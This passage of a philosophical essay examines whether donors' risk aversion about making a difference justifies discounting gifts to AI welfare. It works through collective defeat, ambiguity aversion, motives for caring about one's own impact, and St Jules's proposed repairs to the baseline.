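Greaves and colleagues consider the argument sound but not "entirely watertight", because someone could hold that benevolence is compatible with collective defeat. They find this view unattractive, since benevolence seems to be a virtue partly because it tends to make things go better, including when many people have it. In the talk, Greaves calls the first premise "thorny" and notes, as a reason to doubt it, that no single person can make both agents act differently. She thinks the argument from stochastic dominance is harder to resist because it concerns only one agent. Greaves and colleagues kept both objections in the abstract of the 2024 journal version.

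### Two theories of AI consciousness

In this constructed AI version, exactly one of two theories of consciousness is true, and each has a 50 percent chance. On the first theory, running the right computation is enough for consciousness, and language models on ordinary chips are welfare subjects. On the second, consciousness depends on physical structure, and only systems on brain-like chips are welfare subjects. One foundation can pay to protect the language models, and another can pay to protect the systems on brain-like chips. Each project does 20 units of good if its theory is true and none otherwise. Either foundation could instead give to a health charity and do 9 units of good for certain.

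| Total good done | Computation is enough | Physical structure matters |
|---|---|---|
| Both fund health | 18 | 18 |
| Both fund their AI projects | 20 | 20 |

A foundation that answers 5 percent scores its AI project at 6.9, and one that answers 3 percent scores it at 8.0. Either way, both foundations fund health. Together they do 18 units of good, when they could have done 20 with certainty.

For a single donor, the AI gift stochastically dominated the safe gift only if it could make up for all the suffering of AI systems. Here the amount of suffering doesn't affect the comparison, because the two AI projects improve the world by 2 units more than the two health gifts, whatever the world is like under either theory.

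The result requires fairly even odds. If the foundations answer 5 percent, both refuse their AI projects only when each theory is between about 41 and 59 percent likely. If one theory were 90 percent likely, the foundation with that theory would fund its project.

The assumption that one of the theories must be true is a bigger problem, because it implies that some AI systems are welfare subjects. If there is any chance that none are, the two AI projects might achieve nothing, so they no longer statewise dominate the health gifts.

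Suppose each theory has a 10 percent chance of being true, there is an 80 percent chance that neither is true, and each project does 100 units of good if its theory is true. Together, the AI projects have an expected value of 20, compared with 18 for health, but an 80 percent chance of doing no good. Two foundations that both choose health give up 2 units of expected value, but their combined choice isn't certain to do less good than the AI projects.

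### Independent and shared uncertainty

Strict collective defeat is unlikely in practice, but a community can come close to it by turning down many independent long shots. Suppose 500 donors each choose between 9 units of good for certain and a 1 percent chance of 3,000 units. A donor who answers 5 percent scores the long shot at about 2.5, and one who answers 3 percent scores it at about 7.1, so both choose the certain 9 units. If all 500 donors do the same, they do 4,500 units of good instead of an expected 15,000.

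The risk to the community depends on whether the long shots succeed or fail independently. If they do, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup> = 99.3 percent.

If they all depend on the same fact, and always succeed when it holds, the chance stays at 1 percent.

| All 500 donors fund long shots | Independent | All depend on one fact |
|---|---|---|
| Expected good | 15,000 | 15,000 |
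| Chance that at least one succeeds | 99.3% | 1% |
| Chance of doing more good than 500 safe gifts | 96% | 1% |
| Discount factor for each donor alone (answers 5%) | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Discount factor for the 500 as one agent (answers 5%) | 0.84 | 0.084 |

If the projects are independent, almost all of the risk disappears for the group as a whole, yet each donor still applies a twelvefold discount. The group faces a larger version of each donor's gamble if the projects all depend on one fact, and it then has the same reason to refuse.

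AI welfare grants fall between these two cases. The constructed $10,000 gift had a 0.024 percent chance of making a difference, partly because it paid for only a fiftieth of a campaign. If 500 donors each gave $10,000, they would pay for ten campaigns. If AI systems are welfare subjects, each campaign has a 12 percent chance of helping them in a way that would not have happened without it. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is then 72 percent, assuming the campaigns are otherwise independent. There is a 10 percent chance that the systems are welfare subjects, so the overall chance of making a difference is 7.2 percent. For donors who answer 5 percent, the discount factor rises from 0.011 for one gift to about 0.20 for all 500.

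More donors could raise the 7.2 percent towards 10 percent, but never above it. Pooling therefore weakens the case for discounting a gift because it has only a small chance of tipping a campaign, but it barely affects the discount for doubt about AI welfare.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen uses a similar example to argue against ignoring tiny chances of making a difference. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many cheap defences, each very unlikely to work. Someone who ignores tiny chances would launch none of them, even though launching many would almost certainly stop the asteroid. Kosonen argues it is plausible that people should consider whether the group has a reasonable chance of making a difference.

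A commenter on the *Summary* asks why a person should care about the group's probability instead of the effects of her own options. For someone who only wants good outcomes, this objection seems right. She can compare the expected value of launching one more defence with its cost, without treating the group as an agent. But this doesn't help a donor who wants to be sure of making a difference, because her problem arises when she considers her own option in isolation.

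A single donor can also pool bets. Clatterbuck describes a donor, Shane, who spreads his money over five kinds of animal that each have a 10 percent chance of being sentient. If those chances are independent, he has a 41 percent chance of helping at least one kind. Clatterbuck gives 50 percent, which would be correct only if no two kinds could both be sentient. That assumption would be strange for shrimp and honeybees, but it resembles the case of the two rival theories of AI consciousness.

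Suppose Shane thinks there is an equal chance that the five animals' sentience is independent and that either all or none of them are sentient. His chance of helping some animal is then about 25 percent. Clatterbuck points out that someone who simply gives less weight to the welfare of small animals would not consider the combined bets any better than the separate ones. A donor who wants to make a difference may have to consider the combination better, and might end up funding the very animals she hoped to avoid.

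An AI welfare donor can copy Shane to some extent by supporting work on several kinds of system that different theories favor.

### Whose difference counts?

So far the donor has wanted her own gift to make a difference, but she could apply the same attitude to all her lifetime giving, to a movement she belongs to, or to humanity as a whole. Each choice gives a different discount, so she needs a reason for picking one.

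A donor who uses p² and faces the choice from Greaves's talk once a year, with independent coin tosses, takes Safe if she considers one year alone. If she considers eight years together, she takes Risky every time, because that scores 16.07 lives against 16 for Safe. With seven years, Risky scores 13.83 against 14, so she takes Safe. A donor with 30 years of giving ahead would therefore plan to take Risky every year, then abandon the plan when seven years remained.

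Counting the good she has already done doesn't prevent this if she uses a risk-weighting function, because a known amount adds the same to every option. It can change her choice if she instead values the total good she does by its square root. Someone who has done no good yet would then prefer a sure 10 units to a 10 percent chance of 150, but someone who has already done 1,000 units would prefer the gamble. Her view of an AI welfare grant would depend on how generous she had been in the past, which seems irrelevant to whether the grant is good.

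Donors face even less risk if they consider the difference their whole movement makes, rather than the difference each of them makes over a lifetime. Greaves and colleagues note that strong collective defeat cannot occur within a group whose members are averse to risk in the difference they make together. Rio and Renzo would both choose Risky if they thought this way. But Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only those two people rather than everyone. They suspect that widening it leads away from difference-making and back to ordinary benevolence, though they don't work this out.

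For AI welfare, widening the group can reverse the donor's choice. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI systems are suffering, and that their suffering would make the world worse by 1,000 units. A health gift adds 10 units for certain, and an AI gift adds 100 if the systems are suffering. The donor who answers 5 percent scores the health gift at 10 and the AI gift at 2.9.

Now treat humanity as the agent. People built the AI systems, so if humanity had done nothing, there would be no AI suffering. Any suffering counts as part of the difference humanity makes. Leaving aside everything else people do, the two options look like this:

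| Difference humanity makes | AI systems are suffering (10%) | They are not welfare subjects (90%) | Average | Score (answers 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the health gift | −990 | 10 | −90 | −139.5 |
| With the AI gift | −900 | 0 | −90 | −134.6 |

Humanity should prefer the AI gift, because it reduces the worst harm that humanity might be doing. The same attitude to risk now works like outcome risk aversion. A smaller group would get this result only if it included the companies that build the systems. A movement of donors alone could still regard AI suffering as part of the background.

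The donor can avoid these problems by insisting that only her own gift counts. But she then needs a reason other than the good of the world to care about that gift in particular.

### Unclear probabilities

Some donors may be bothered less by the low probability that AI systems are welfare subjects than by how uncertain that probability is. These donors are ambiguity averse about the difference they make. They may make mostly the same choices as risk-averse donors, but Greaves and colleagues find that only one of their two objections to difference-making risk aversion also applies to ambiguity aversion.

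Under the model described earlier, which averages the best and worst expected values, a donor with this attitude never prefers a stochastically dominated option. If one option stochastically dominates another under every probability in the range, it also has a higher expected difference under each. Its best and worst expected values are therefore both higher, so the donor prefers it. In Swap and sweeten, the coin is known to be fair, so she maximises expected value and takes the better option however small the bonus.

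Collective defeat does carry over. Greaves and colleagues return to the two urns of red and black balls, one with an even mixture and the other with unknown proportions. Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn, and someone then draws one ball from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10 + x lives.

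Suppose x is 0.5 and both women think the chance of black in the unknown urn is between 40 and 60 percent. If each puts three quarters of the weight on her lowest chance of winning and a quarter on her highest, she scores the unknown urn at 10.5 × 0.45, or about 4.7, and the known urn at 5. Both therefore choose the known urn, exactly one of them wins, and 10 lives are saved. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, and 10.5 lives would have been saved for certain.

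If they were averse to ambiguity in the total instead, they could both choose the unknown urn. Neither would know her own chance of winning, but they would know for certain what they would achieve together.

The two foundations with rival theories of consciousness face the same problem if each thinks its theory has between a 30 and 70 percent chance of being true. With the same weights, each scores its AI project at 20 × 0.4 = 8 and so funds health, which scores 9. As before, they are certain to lose 2 units between them, but only if one of the theories must be true.

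In the talk, Greaves suggests that ambiguity aversion may be easier to defend than risk aversion for someone who accepts the argument from stochastic dominance but not the one from collective defeat. Ambiguity aversion is also relevant to AI, because Clatterbuck expects the probabilities for digital minds to be even more ambiguous than those for animals. She reports an argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that donors who ignore ambiguity reward ignorance. A speculative project can have a high expected value just because nobody has the evidence to rule out an enormous benefit, and its supporters then have little incentive to look for that evidence.

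Clatterbuck gives the example that rocks might be conscious. Anyone who gives this a small probability could end up devoting everything to the welfare of rocks, because there are so many of them. People who resist this conclusion may do so because they have much better grounds for their estimate about shrimp than for the one about rocks. AI systems are harder to place because there is evidence about them, but much of it is behaviour they learned from human writing.

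Even so, moderate ambiguity aversion supports only a limited discount. If the chance that AI systems are welfare subjects lies between 0 and 20 percent, a donor who puts three quarters of the weight on the lowest figure and the rest on the highest treats the chance as 5 percent, half the midpoint. With those weights, no range centred on 10 percent gives a larger discount. A tenfold discount would require her to put 95 percent of the weight on the lowest figure.

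Since better evidence could remove her objection, Clatterbuck suggests that an ambiguity-averse donor might pay for research on sentience instead of avoiding the subject.

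## What could justify caring about one's own difference

A donor who wants her own gift to help somebody, even when another gift would do more good on average, has to explain why her own role matters so much to her. Greaves and colleagues suspect that the reason is usually a wish for a meaningful life. Other reasons are possible, some of them less personal, and they differ greatly in how well they support discounting AI welfare.

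### An aim that differs from person to person

Philosophers call an aim agent-relative if it gives different people different goals. "That my children do well" is agent-relative, because you and I have different children, while "that children do well" is agent-neutral. The wish to make a difference is agent-relative, since Rio wants Rio to save lives and Renzo wants Renzo to save them.

Greaves and colleagues find this suspicious because helping others is normally a goal that everyone shares. They quote the philosopher Liam Murphy, who holds that only principles of beneficence give us all the same aim. He contrasts them with a rule against killing, which forbids me to kill one innocent person even to stop others from killing several, so my aim is that I do not kill anyone myself. Under a principle of beneficence, I should step aside if my help would prevent someone else from helping more.

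Greaves and colleagues allow that a benevolent person may give extra weight to her own family and friends. This doesn't help the donor choosing between cataract operations and AI welfare, because the patients and the AI systems are all strangers to her.

Jacinta jumped into the pond ahead of Abdullah, a better rescuer, because she wanted to be the one who saved the child, even at some risk to the child. This is the crudest kind of agent-relative aim. Greaves and colleagues call her preference morally inappropriate as well as non-benevolent, because the child's safety should have been her main concern. The donor doesn't have to share this fault, because she compares outcomes with and without her gift. An AI welfare donor would resemble Jacinta if she insisted on running her own project when an experienced group could use the money better.

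Jon, another of their characters, does compare outcomes. He hears of a landslide in a neighbouring town and can join the rescue with almost no sacrifice. If the landslide is mild, he will save two people and one will still die. If it is severe, he will save six and fourteen will still die. Jon hopes it is severe because he would then save more people. The economist Brian Duncan calls donors with a similar attitude impact philanthropists. Such a donor "cannot enjoy saving children if the children save themselves".

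Greaves and colleagues then imagine Jon with an illness, using the same numbers. A mild illness would shorten his life by three years, and therapy could restore two of them. A severe one would shorten it by 20 years, and therapy could restore six. It would be crazy for Jon to hope for the severe illness and die 13 years earlier just so therapy could restore more years. They see no reason to judge the landslide differently.

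Jon has a partial defence. He can't choose how bad the landslide is, and if he could, any extra deaths he caused would count against the difference he made. So his hope never leads him to do anything worse than help. He might also value helping in a severe disaster while regretting the disaster. Greaves and colleagues leave open whether this makes his attitude compatible with benevolence.

They add that the comparison with self-interest also applies to risk aversion. We can illustrate this with a woman who has a 50 percent chance of having a disease. If she has it, she will live another 10 years, and if not, another 40. An exercise programme would add five years either way. A drug would add 12 years if she has the disease and nothing if she doesn't. She can't combine the two.

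If her aversion to risk in the years she gains matches that of a donor who answers 5 percent to the earlier question about saving 1,000 people, she scores the drug at 4.1 years and chooses exercise. But she would live another 22 or 40 years with the drug, and another 15 or 45 with exercise. The drug gives her more years on average and protects her better against an early death. Refusing it because she might turn out to be healthy would be strange.

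The donor makes a similar mistake if AI systems would be suffering if they were welfare subjects. Her AI gift fails when there is no suffering to relieve. If she later learned that the systems felt nothing, she could regret the operations she might have funded, but she would also have some reason to be relieved.

### The wish for a meaningful life

Greaves and colleagues say, again on anecdotal evidence, that people often keep these preferences even after they understand the conflict with benevolence. They suggest that the preferences express "a sort of pseudo-benevolence" and really stem from a desire for a more meaningful life.

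This would explain all their cases. Jacinta will be glad if Abdullah saves the child, but the day means more to her if she does it herself. Jon's life gains moral significance if he rescues six people instead of two. A donor who saves hundreds of children by paying for bednets has done something significant with her life. If she pays for work to prevent extinction and it changes nothing, she has given up her money for nothing. The philosopher Bradley Monton uses this idea of wasted sacrifice to argue that an altruist should not maximise expected value when the chance of success is tiny and the possible gain is enormous.

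Monton's argument concerns odds like Evie's, one in a trillion trillion, where the sacrifice is almost certain to be wasted. It has less force against spending on AI welfare. In the earlier example, a foundation that paid for a whole campaign had a 1.2 percent chance of making a difference, which is low but far higher than Evie's.

Greaves and colleagues think their diagnosis is true of many donors but not all. Some people don't believe that extinction work does more good in expectation. Others may feel that, as a matter of compassion or justice, people who need health care now have a stronger claim to help. A donor with one of these reasons should state it instead of appealing to risk. We could tell the motives apart by asking what she would do if researchers proved that AI systems can suffer. Someone moved by compassion for patients might still choose the operations, but someone worried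 about achieving nothing would have much less reason to.

Philosophers also disagree about how selfish the wish for meaning is. Susan Wolf explains it as a kind of altruistic love for things of value. A 2019 article, *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?*, objects that this explains why we want people to do good things, but not why we want to do them ourselves. It argues that the second wish is closer to a selfish form of love. On its account, the thought of disappearing from the universe without a trace makes us anxious, and we pursue achievements to make our deaths less final. If so, a donor's discount on AI welfare may reflect her feelings about her own death more than anything about AI.

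Greaves and colleagues also argue that the motive may be incoherent. Many donors hope to find meaning by being benevolent. Once such a donor accepts that her preference conflicts with benevolence, she can't consistently think that acting on it gives her life the meaning that benevolence would. She would be settling for what they call a "semi-egoistic halfway house" when she could be truly benevolent. They note that Jon Elster has raised a similar objection to people who give for the warm glow.

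This argument works against donors who want meaning through benevolence, but not against a donor who wants a definite achievement, such as knowing that certain people can see because of her. She is no more incoherent than a surgeon who takes pride in operating well, though she can't also claim to be choosing whatever is best for others.

Even for her, success may not be all that matters. Someone who spends years developing a vaccine that fails its final trial hasn't obviously led a less meaningful life. A donor who pays for a careful study of AI consciousness might likewise feel that her life is no less meaningful if the study finds no welfare to protect.

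Meaning also belongs to a life as a whole, so it leads to a different kind of discount from the one the formulas give. Suppose the donor gives $10,000 a year for 30 years. If 25 of her gifts pay for cataract operations, she is almost certain to have helped many people, and she can give the other five to AI welfare without putting that at risk. If she is looking for meaning, it is natural for her view of a grant to depend on how much good she has already done, though this seemed odd earlier. She then has less reason to avoid AI welfare as her record grows.

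Greaves and colleagues don't assume consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right. They therefore allow that moral reasons other than benevolence could support the donor's preference, and they don't call difference-making preferences wrong in general. But they think benevolence is often the most important consideration, and that departing from it is wrong in those cases.

They compare the donor with Jim, from a thought experiment by Bernard Williams. Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 people. Their captain offers to let 19 go if Jim shoots one himself. Most philosophers think Jim should accept, but those who reject consequentialism generally add that he has a strong moral reason not to kill, which conflicts with benevolence. The donor is harder to defend this way, because donors usually intend their preference to be benevolent.

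A donor who openly says she gives partly for the sake of her own life avoids this objection. She can reasonably spend less on AI welfare than its expected value warrants, at least with her own money. But her reason doesn't make the work less valuable, so it gives other people no grounds for adopting her discount.

### Observers who object to waste

People can have a similar attitude to someone else's giving, so the preference may not be only a concern with oneself. Clatterbuck imagines a major philanthropist, Jane, who withdraws millions of dollars from programmes against child malnutrition and spends them on improving conditions at insect farms. Jane thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the insects are sentient, but there are so many of them that helping them has more expected value.

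An observer might protest that Jane is almost certainly wasting the money. The observer's own life won't become more meaningful if Jane changes her mind, and the meaning of Jane's life seems irrelevant to the protest. The observer seems instead to think it is bad when an effort to help others helps nobody, whoever makes the effort.

The observer may have other reasons to protest, such as caring more about children than about insects, however much insects can feel, or objecting that Jane is taking away help that children already rely on. Changing the case removes both reasons. Suppose Jane has not yet funded anything and is choosing between two projects for sick children. One would certainly cure 10,000 of them. The other has a 1 percent chance of producing a treatment that cures two million, or 20,000 on average.

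An observer who dislikes waste should object to the second project as strongly as to the insect farms. Many people would probably object less, because they expect most medical research to fail and support it anyway. If so, much of the protest about insects comes from something other than the low odds.

The observer also chooses which mistake to worry about. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that an appeal to caution doesn't by itself settle this choice. Caution means restricting fishing on suggestive evidence that fish feel pain if we most want to avoid hurting fish, but waiting for stronger evidence if we most want to protect the people who catch and eat them.

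One of the books Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review, *The Edge of Sentience* by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, opens with the story of Kate Bainbridge. Her doctors kept her intubated without sedation for months because they wrongly assumed she was not conscious. That sedatives might have been wasted on her would be a poor defence of the doctors. Birch argues that mistakes of this kind tend to be worse than treating something as sentient when it isn't. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that this depends on how often each mistake occurs and how much harm it does, and that the science needed to settle those questions is disputed.

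Jane's critic stresses the 99 percent chance of waste and says little about the 1 percent chance of neglecting a vast number of suffering insects. Someone else could call leaving the insects as they are "risky". In a commentary on Birch's book, the philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki asks for a clearer distinction among competing forms of risk aversion because they have different policy implications.

If the protest does express a dislike of waste for its own sake, the attitude is agent-neutral, which answers one objection to it. It still conflicts with stochastic dominance, because an observer who judges each gift by the difference it makes will recommend the same gifts as a donor who judges them that way.

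The observer can often avoid the conflict by considering what everyone's giving achieves together. But then spending a few million dollars on digital minds adds almost nothing to the risk of waste, because other donors' money is practically certain to help a great many people.

The wider view would still count against spending a large share of the world's resources on AI welfare. In Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's server-farm world, there is a 99 percent chance that a whole civilisation is serving machines that feel nothing. A dislike of waste is a good reason to limit how much depends on one uncertain claim about consciousness. Spending on AI welfare is far below such a limit today, so Jane's case gives little support for discounting the next grant.

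### Being the cause of something good

Many people think it matters what a person actually causes, as well as what she makes more likely. The philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed this as "moral luck". In a standard example, two people drive home equally drunk. One arrives safely, and the other kills a child who runs into the road. We blame the second driver far more, although the two differ only in luck.

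We seem to treat praise similarly. If two donors fund equally promising campaigns and only one campaign succeeds, only one donor has helped to improve anything. A donor who cares about what she actually achieves therefore has a reason to avoid gifts that will probably fail.

Greaves and colleagues accept that something like a person's direct causal impact might matter morally. They connect it with Williams's idea of integrity and with Ralph Wedgwood's idea that people can be more or less involved in what happens. But Jacinta's case shows that being the cause can't always be good. A defender could say that people get credit for a good result only if they didn't make such a result less likely. Jacinta would then get no credit for pushing ahead of Abdullah, but a donor who paid for an extra cataract operation would still get credit for it.

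Even in this form, the defence supports the preference only weakly. We judge the two drivers differently afterwards, but they were equally wrong to get into the car. Similarly, a donor whose campaign fails may get less credit without having made a worse choice. If she chooses her gifts for the credit, her motive is close to what Greaves and colleagues call "personal moral glory" in their discussion of Jon.

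Being a cause is also easier than making a difference. The constructed $10,000 gift had a 0.024 percent chance of making a difference, largely because it had only a 2 percent chance of leading to an extra campaign. But 50 such gifts fund each successful campaign, and we could say that all 50 donors helped to cause the success. If helping in this way counts as causing something good, each donor has a 1.2 percent chance of having done so. For a donor who answers 5 percent, the discount factor then rises from 0.011 to 0.093.

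As with pooled gifts, this removes the discount for giving a small amount but not the discount for doubt about AI welfare.

If causing good matters, so does causing harm. Any suffering of the systems an AI company runs therefore counts as part of the difference the company makes, as in the example of humanity as the agent. If there is a 10 percent chance of such suffering and a protective measure would prevent all of it, a company that answers 5 percent gives the benefit a weight of 15 percent. A donor with the same attitude gives it a weight of 2.9 percent.

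The company should therefore be willing to pay about five times as much as the donor to prevent the same suffering, and 50% more than expected value alone would justify. The importance of being a cause gives a company more reason to care about the welfare of its own systems, so the company cannot cite it as a reason to ignore that welfare.

### The value of improvement

Someone could also argue that the value lies in the world instead of in the donor. Two lives can have the same total happiness but differ in its order. Over four periods, one person's happiness might rise from 2 to 4, 6 and 8, while another's falls from 8 to 6, 4 and 2. Many people think the first life is better because it improves. If the same is true of the world, a benevolent person should care whether it improves as well as how much good it contains in total.

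But the shape of a life depends on how it changes over time, whereas the difference a donor makes is a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose AI suffering would grow from 100 to 150 units, and a campaign holds it to 120. The campaign makes a difference of 30 units, even though the world still gets worse.

Valuing improvement doesn't make someone risk averse, even when improvement and difference coincide. Suppose the world would otherwise stay the same, and a donor counts each unit of improvement as 1.5 units. The value of a health gift that adds 10 units for certain rises from 10 to 15. The expected value of an AI gift with a 10 percent chance of adding 150 units rises from 15 to 22.5. Both have risen by half, so the AI gift is still ahead. The donor still needs a reason to prefer the surer improvement.

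It is also doubtful that our judgments about individual lives apply to the history of the world. A person whose life gets worse can remember better times and dread what is coming, and it is hard to ignore those feelings when we imagine her life. Nobody lives through the whole history of the world in this way. The value of improvement therefore does not support a discount on AI welfare. If AI systems can suffer, treating them better counts as an improvement just as much as restoring a patient's sight does.

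### A rule of thumb for people with limited knowledge

A donor might care about her own difference only as a guide to promoting the general good. She can estimate what her gift will do but has no idea how much good and bad the whole world contains. She would therefore look for gifts that will probably make things better, as the best she can do with what she knows. The philosopher Frank Jackson has argued similarly that a person who wants the best overall outcome should often look after her own family and friends, because she knows their needs best.

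Her ignorance of the baseline is a good reason to think in terms of differences, but it isn't a reason to be risk-averse about the difference she makes. She can maximise the expected difference without knowing anything about the baseline, and this ranks her options the same way as the expected value of the whole outcome does.

If she wants to be cautious on behalf of the world, she has to consider how small her gift is beside everything else. The donor who valued her lifetime good by its square root became willing to gamble once she had done a lot of good, and the same happens if she applies the square root to all the good in the world. Suppose her gift has a 10 percent chance of adding 150 units of good, and the rest of the world contains a million units whether or not the gift pays off. Her aversion to risk then makes the gift worth only about 0.0005 units less than its average of 15, so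 she prefers it to a sure 10.

Knowing how good the rest of the world is wouldn't change the discount that a risk-weighting function applies, but this defence assumes that the donor doesn't know. If her uncertainty is very large and independent of what her gift achieves, the gift hardly changes the overall risk, and her weighted score is close to the expected difference. As with Tarsney's result on background uncertainty, the independence is doubtful for AI welfare. Still, uncertainty about the rest of the world tends to weaken the case for avoiding risk with a small gift.

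The donor may also know less about her own effects than she thinks. Greaves and colleagues point out that global health projects have very uncertain effects on the further future, perhaps more uncertain than the effects of work to prevent extinction. Suppose a health gift does 10 units of good soon, and its later effects are equally likely to add or subtract 50. The gift does 10 units of good on average, but a donor who answers 5 percent scores it at about −5.5 and would rather do nothing. A donor who answers 3 percent scores it at about 0.2. Donors who consider the health charity safe are leaving out these later effects, and they need a reason to.

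A better justification for the rule of thumb is that it protects against wishful thinking. Supporters of a speculative project may overestimate its chances, and it could take decades to prove them wrong. A cataract charity, by contrast, can count the patients who recover their sight. Holden Karnofsky has a similar worry about rewarding ignorance.

A donor who distrusts an estimate can lower it directly. In the earlier example, an AI project would do 1,000,000 units of good if it succeeded, and its supporters might put the chance of success at 10 percent. If she thinks 4 percent is more realistic, the project's expected difference falls from 100,000 to 40,000, the same as the health charity's. If she instead uses 5 percent and also applies her weighting function to that figure, the score falls to about 7,100. The supporters' optimism can't justify this second cut, because she has already corrected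 for it. The rule of thumb can therefore justify a lower estimate of what AI welfare work will achieve, but no further discount for risk.

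## Which versions of the discount can be defended

A donor who openly gives for the sake of her own life can still choose among several forms of difference-making risk aversion. Every calculation so far has compared a gift with what would have happened if the donor had done nothing. That baseline causes its own problems, and fixing them can shrink the discount on AI welfare or even turn it into a bonus.

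### Why doing nothing becomes attractive

Michael St Jules commented on Rethink Priorities' (2026) announcement of its Cross-Cause Fund that most charitable projects look worse than doing nothing on many difference-making views. A campaign for farmed hens, for example, changes how people use land, which affects enormous numbers of wild insects. Nobody knows whether the insects gain or lose. If the donor gives extra weight to harm, the possible loss counts for more than the equally likely gain, and it can outweigh everything the campaign does for hens.

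In St Jules's simplest illustration, the world is worth 0 if a tornado strikes and 1 if it doesn't, and there are two equally likely states. If the donor does nothing, the tornado strikes in the first state. If she acts, the small disturbances she causes shift it to the second state. The chance of a tornado is 50 percent either way, so she has no reason to prefer either option. But acting gains 1 in the first state and loses 1 in the second, and a donor who uses p² scores acting at −1 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5. She would act only if the gain were more than 3.

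Any gift can have accidental effects like this. The problem remains even though harm and benefit are equally likely, because they occur in different states. The donor therefore can't assume that the preference favors giving to cataract operations, since it may favor keeping her money.

Difference-making risk aversion can even favor the AI gift. People who live longer eat more meat, so saving lives might harm farmed animals. In one constructed case, a health gift does 10 units of good for people but has a 5 percent chance of causing 150 units of animal suffering. An AI gift has a 10 percent chance of doing 20 units of good, with no side effects. The health gift is better on average, at 2.5 units against 2. But a donor who answers 5 percent to the question about saving 1,000 people scores the health gift at −1.4 and the AI gift at 0.6.

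The baseline also depends on what the donor is already doing. Suppose a health gift does 10 units of good for certain, and an AI gift has a 10 percent chance of doing 80. If the donor who answers 5 percent currently gives to neither, she scores the AI gift at 2.3 and gives to health. But if she already has a standing order to the AI project, "doing nothing" means letting it run. Switching to health would then have a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 units and a 10 percent chance of losing 70. She scores that at −2, so she keeps giving to the AI project, even though switching would do more good on average. St Jules calls this status quo bias.

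He adds that the preference can stop a donor from persuading others to take fewer risks. Suppose a foundation is about to fund an AI project with an even chance of adding or destroying 100 units of good. The donor who answers 5 percent scores the project at −31 and would not fund it herself. If she persuaded the foundation to fund something certain to do 10 units of good instead, she would add 110 units if the project was going to fail and remove 90 if it was going to succeed. She scores persuasion at −21, so she does not attempt it.

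A donor could leave out side effects whose direction she can't predict, as the Cross-Cause Fund does for now. In the discussion of the announcement, Laura Duffy explained that the model excludes second-order effects, such as those on soil animals, because their size and direction are deeply uncertain and there is no framework yet for treating them evenly across projects. Leaving them out is reasonable when building a model, but harder to defend as part of a donor's difference-making risk aversion. A donor who worries that her gift may do nothing or cause harm has no obvious reason to count one uncertainty and ignore a larger one. This may soon matter in practice for the fund, since Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* lists indirect effects among the next additions to the model.

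### Treating gains and losses more evenly

One of several repairs St Jules proposes is to measure the difference in both directions. The donor scores the gift against doing nothing, scores doing nothing against the gift, and subtracts the second score from the first. In the tornado case, both scores are −0.5, so the result is zero and she is indifferent, as she should be.

This nearly abolishes the discount on AI welfare. For an all-or-nothing gift with a chance p of doing b units of good, the two-way score is

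m(p) × b + [1 − m(1 − p)] × b.

With m(p) = p², this comes to 2p × b, twice the expected difference. A sure gift also scores twice its value, so the donor ranks the sure gift and the uncertain one as a risk-neutral person would. For the donor who answers 5 percent, the discount factor at a 10 percent chance of success rises from 0.29 to 0.89. For the constructed $10,000 grant with a 0.024 percent chance of making a difference, it rises from 0.011 to 0.77.

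A donor can also keep a single direction but use an S-shaped curve that flattens for large losses as well as large gains. St Jules suggests the arctangent. Suppose the donor values a difference of d units at arctan(d/50). In the tornado case, the gain and the loss cancel out. A sure 10 units scores 0.197, and a 10 percent chance of 150 units scores 0.125, the same as a sure 6.3 units. The expected difference is 15 units, so the discount factor is about 0.42, and she still prefers health.

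This repair preserves a substantial discount, and St Jules expects it to favor beings that are more likely to be sentient. But a donor who uses it gives little weight to disasters. With the same curve, she would accept a gift that has a 90 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10 percent chance of destroying 1,000, although it does 91 units of harm on average. She still violates stochastic dominance in Swap and sweeten whenever the bonus is below about 0.8.

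### Sorting the outcomes first

The donor could instead list the possible outcomes with the gift from worst to best, do the same for the outcomes without it, and compare the lists position by position, ignoring which state each outcome belongs to. She then applies her attitude to risk to the differences. In the tornado case, both lists are 0, 1, so every difference is zero.

Sorting guarantees that the donor never chooses a stochastically dominated gift. In the earlier case, the donor who answers 5 percent chose a safe gift that was dominated by the AI gift. The world would end at −15 or 0 without either gift, and at 0 or 13 with the AI gift. After sorting, the AI gift improves the worst outcome from −15 to 0 and the best from 0 to 13. She now scores it at 13.7, against 10 for the safe gift, so she chooses the AI gift.

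At lower odds, sorting may change nothing. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI systems are suffering, that their suffering would make the world 1,000 units worse, and that an AI gift would relieve 150 of those units. The world in which they suffer is the worst one with or without the gift, so sorting leaves the differences unchanged and the gift keeps its discount factor of 0.29.

That result assumes the donor knows everything else about the world. If the rest of the world's value is very uncertain and independent of whether AI systems can suffer, the gift moves almost every point on the sorted list up by about its average of 15 units. The donor then scores it at close to 15, and the discount almost disappears. As with Tarsney's result, this independence is doubtful for AI welfare, so some of the discount may remain.

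Sorting also changes what the donor cares about. She wanted to know whether her gift helped anyone, which depends on the actual state of the world. After sorting, she may instead compare a world in which AI systems suffer with one in which they feel nothing. The welfare of beings she can't affect also influences her choice. St Jules acknowledges both drawbacks. A donor who accepts them is close to caring about the whole outcome, and she may find it simpler to do that directly.

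### Giving up the special place of inaction

The last group of repairs drops the assumption that doing nothing is the natural comparison. The donor could instead compare each option with one picked at random, with the best or worst available, or with every other option in turn.

St Jules found that these methods can favor risky bets more than risk neutrality does. He compares saving one life for certain with a one in a million chance of saving a million. The sure option looks terrible by comparison because a million people die in the one state where the long shot would have saved them, while choosing the long shot usually loses only one life.

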